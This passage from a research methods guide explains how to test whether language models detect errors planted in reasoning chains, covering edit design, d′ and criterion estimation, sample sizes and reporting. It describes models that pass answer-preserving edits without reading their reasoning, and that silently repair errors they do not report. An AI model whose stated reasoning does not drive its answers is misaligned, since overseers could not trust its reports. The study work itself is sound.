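Each corrupted chain should contain one error that leads to a known answer, except for the chains with cancelling errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people find errors, used 42 such chains, and people verified every one. For larger sets, a program can do some of the checking. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses puzzles about routes through a network, and a search program confirms that each edit makes the old answer impossible and the new one possible. Tsui had one language model insert errors into word problems and another confirm that they led to wrong answers, which is quicker but less certain.

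The intact chains should receive a harmless edit at the same point, such as "6 × 4 = 24" for "4 × 6 = 24", because even harmless edits can change answers. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording test questions, includes an edit that swaps easily confused words. Average accuracy stayed almost unchanged for every model, but around fifty answers changed for each, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The researcher therefore needs to compare individual answers as well as averages.

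A model can score well on edits that preserve the answer without reading its reasoning chain. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, accuracy on these edits rose from 79% to 97% during training, while accuracy on edits that changed the answer fell from 63% to 21%. A model that ignored both kinds of edit would produce this pattern.

The same procedure should make both kinds of edit, so that neither leaves a mark the other lacks. For example, when Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of a chain and put the final answer back, a visible seam remained. The chains should also omit the final answer line, because Garcia found that many models copy it.

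### Collecting the answers

Scoring should record which answer the model gives, not just whether the answer changes. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues did this in *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) with two medical models that answer questions about scans. They changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and worked out in advance which answer the edited reasoning implied. A model that changes its answer at random would pass a test that counts changes but would often fail one that requires the implied answer. They acknowledge that the two scores are the same on yes-or-no questions.

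The way a researcher presents an edited reasoning chain can matter more than the content of the edit. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the edited text as evidence in the prompt, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the text implied 33% of the time. When they put the same text where the model's own reasoning would go, it gave that answer 74% of the time. MedGemma's rate rose only from 56% to 62%. Harmless paraphrases changed 1.7% and 2.8% of the answers, so general sensitivity to rewording can't explain the larger effects.

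The main test should therefore place the chain where the model's own reasoning would go. Who wrote the chain matters less, at least in one small model. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line in 69% of chains it had written and 63% of chains supplied to it, a difference that was not significant.

The researcher would collect one answer immediately and another after letting the model continue. Nothing in either prompt should mention errors.

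### Collecting the verdicts

The model gives its verdicts in separate runs that start with the same chains. It rates how sure it is that a chain contains an error, then names the wrong step if it reports one.

Confidence ratings may be useless for some models. Chen and colleagues asked their overseers for ratings from 0 to 100. Qwen3-next-80B's ratings averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Ratings this similar add almost no information to the verdicts, so the probabilities of the two answer words would be a better source for an ROC curve. Gemma-3-27B's ratings were more informative, falling from 91.3 to 75.6.

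To shift the model's criterion, the prompt would state that 10%, 50% or 90% of the chains contain errors. Changing the temperature would be unsuitable because Cacioli found that it also changes sensitivity. The same chains can be used with all three statements because the model judges each one in a separate conversation and can't count how many were wrong. Half of the prompts would ask whether the chain contains an error and half whether every step is correct, to cancel any preference for "yes" or "no".

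A model that reports no error should still be asked to pick the most suspicious step. People can sometimes locate things they say they did not notice. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 107 of 374 participants said they had not noticed an unexpected object, but 64% of those 107 correctly chose which side it had appeared on, where guessing would give 50%. If a model accepts corrupted chains but picks the corrupted step more often than chance, it has some sensitivity to the error but a strict criterion for reporting one. The harmless edits show how often it picks an edited step for reasons other than an error.

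### How many chains

The precision of d′ depends on the number of chains and on the criterion. The standard formula, which *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* also uses, is

SE(d′)² = H(1 − H) / (n_corrupt × φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (n_intact × φ(z(FA))²)

where SE is the standard error, the two *n*s are the numbers of chains and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table applies it to three checkers with almost the same d′.

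| H | FA | d′ | c | SE, 100 chains of each kind | SE, 500 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.67 | −1.22 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Estimating a biased checker's sensitivity takes more chains than estimating an unbiased checker's with the same precision. Schwarz gives an example with 14 trials of each kind, where a d′ of about 1.1 is significantly above 0 for a neutral observer but not for a lenient one.

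With 500 chains of each kind, a researcher comparing two independent sets of verdicts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of about 0.36. With 100 of each kind, the difference would have to be about 0.8. The extreme base rates also make the estimates of d′ somewhat less precise. If a checker with a d′ of 1.68 responded ideally to a stated error rate of 10%, it would raise only about 8 false alarms in 500 intact chains, and the standard error of d′ would rise from 0.09 to 0.15.

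These figures assume that every chain comes from a different question. Suppose the researcher instead makes five corrupted and five intact chains from each of 100 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The 500 chains of each kind then provide only as much information as about 227 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Researchers usually account for this by resampling whole questions, along with all their chains, when they calculate intervals.

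Repeated runs of the same chain don't count as new chains, but they help detect small changes in how readily the model reports an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri sampled eight verdicts per solution because a single deterministic verdict would hide such changes.

Estimating the widths of the two evidence distributions takes more data. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* generally recommends d_a. But in its simulations of memory experiments with 100 participants and only 64 trials, d_a produced too many false positives because the ratio of the widths was poorly estimated.

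A reasonable plan is to use 500 questions whose default answer is correct and 500 whose default answer is wrong, each with one intact and one corrupted chain. Testing every chain at three base rates with two wordings requires 12,000 verdicts per model, fewer than a quarter of the 56,000 answers Cacioli collected from each model.

### Are planted errors too artificial?

Critics can object that models rarely make the errors researchers plant. Jia and Mu accept that their edits are unnatural, but argue that models increasingly receive wrong steps from tools, retrieved documents, other models or attackers. That is a good reason to study planted errors, but it does not justify using the results to predict how a model handles its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on planted errors recognised far fewer natural ones.

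Matching the questions is not enough to make artificial and natural errors comparable. In an experiment in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025), a general review prompt led to repairs in 14 of 26 drafts with artificial errors but only 7 of 26 drafts with natural errors on matched questions. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from 0 to 50 percentage points and another review prompt produced a gap of only 8 points. But the errors clearly differed in kind. The artificial errors changed the numerator of a fraction, while only 4 of the 239 natural wrong answers had an error in the numerator alone and 136 had one in the denominator alone.

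The model can generate better test pairs itself. If a researcher reruns it many times from the same point in a chain, some runs will produce a correct next step and others a wrong one. The two steps in each pair then share the same question and earlier text, and the model wrote both. The experiment should include a set of these pairs and report their d′ separately. Their d′ will probably be lower, because the wrong steps were plausible enough for the model to generate. Tsui's collection of genuine errors from model-written solutions could supplement these pairs.

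### Does asking for a verdict change the behaviour?

Asking whether a chain contains an error probably makes a model check it more carefully. When Yee and colleagues warned models about possible mistakes, some made more visible repairs. A verdict therefore shows what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it detects while solving a problem.

Answers and verdicts therefore need separate runs, and comparing w_intact with w_corrupt is useful because it measures whether the model treats corrupted chains differently when nobody has mentioned errors.

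If the verdicts have a high d′ but w_corrupt equals w_intact, the model can find errors when asked but does not use that ability when it answers. If w_corrupt is much lower than w_intact but the verdicts have a d′ near 0, the model's answers depend on a difference that it does not report. Either silent repair or solving the problem again could cause this.

The researcher can also check whether the model recovers more often from the errors it reports. Comparing small and large errors within the same question would keep differences in question difficulty from producing this correlation. If the model both reports larger errors more often and recovers from them more often, detection is a more plausible cause of the recoveries.

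### What to report

A study of this kind should publish enough for readers to recalculate its results:

- The exact prompts, including the order of the answers, any stated base rate and the sampling settings.
- How the researchers chose the questions, and how many they excluded from each group.
- The model's question-only answers, and how often its default was right.
- The number of right, default, error-implied and other answers in each condition, with refusals and unusable answers listed separately.
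- The number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for chains that lead towards the default and for those that lead away from it.
- The results for untouched chains as well as harmless edits.
- The share of planted errors that people or programs checked, and how many failed the check.
- The values of *b*, w_intact, w_corrupt, d′ and c, with the sign convention for c and any correction for rates of 0 or 1.
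- The ROC curve, or at least the AUC, if the criterion moved far between prompts.
- Separate results for each kind, size and position of error, with intervals based on resampling questions.
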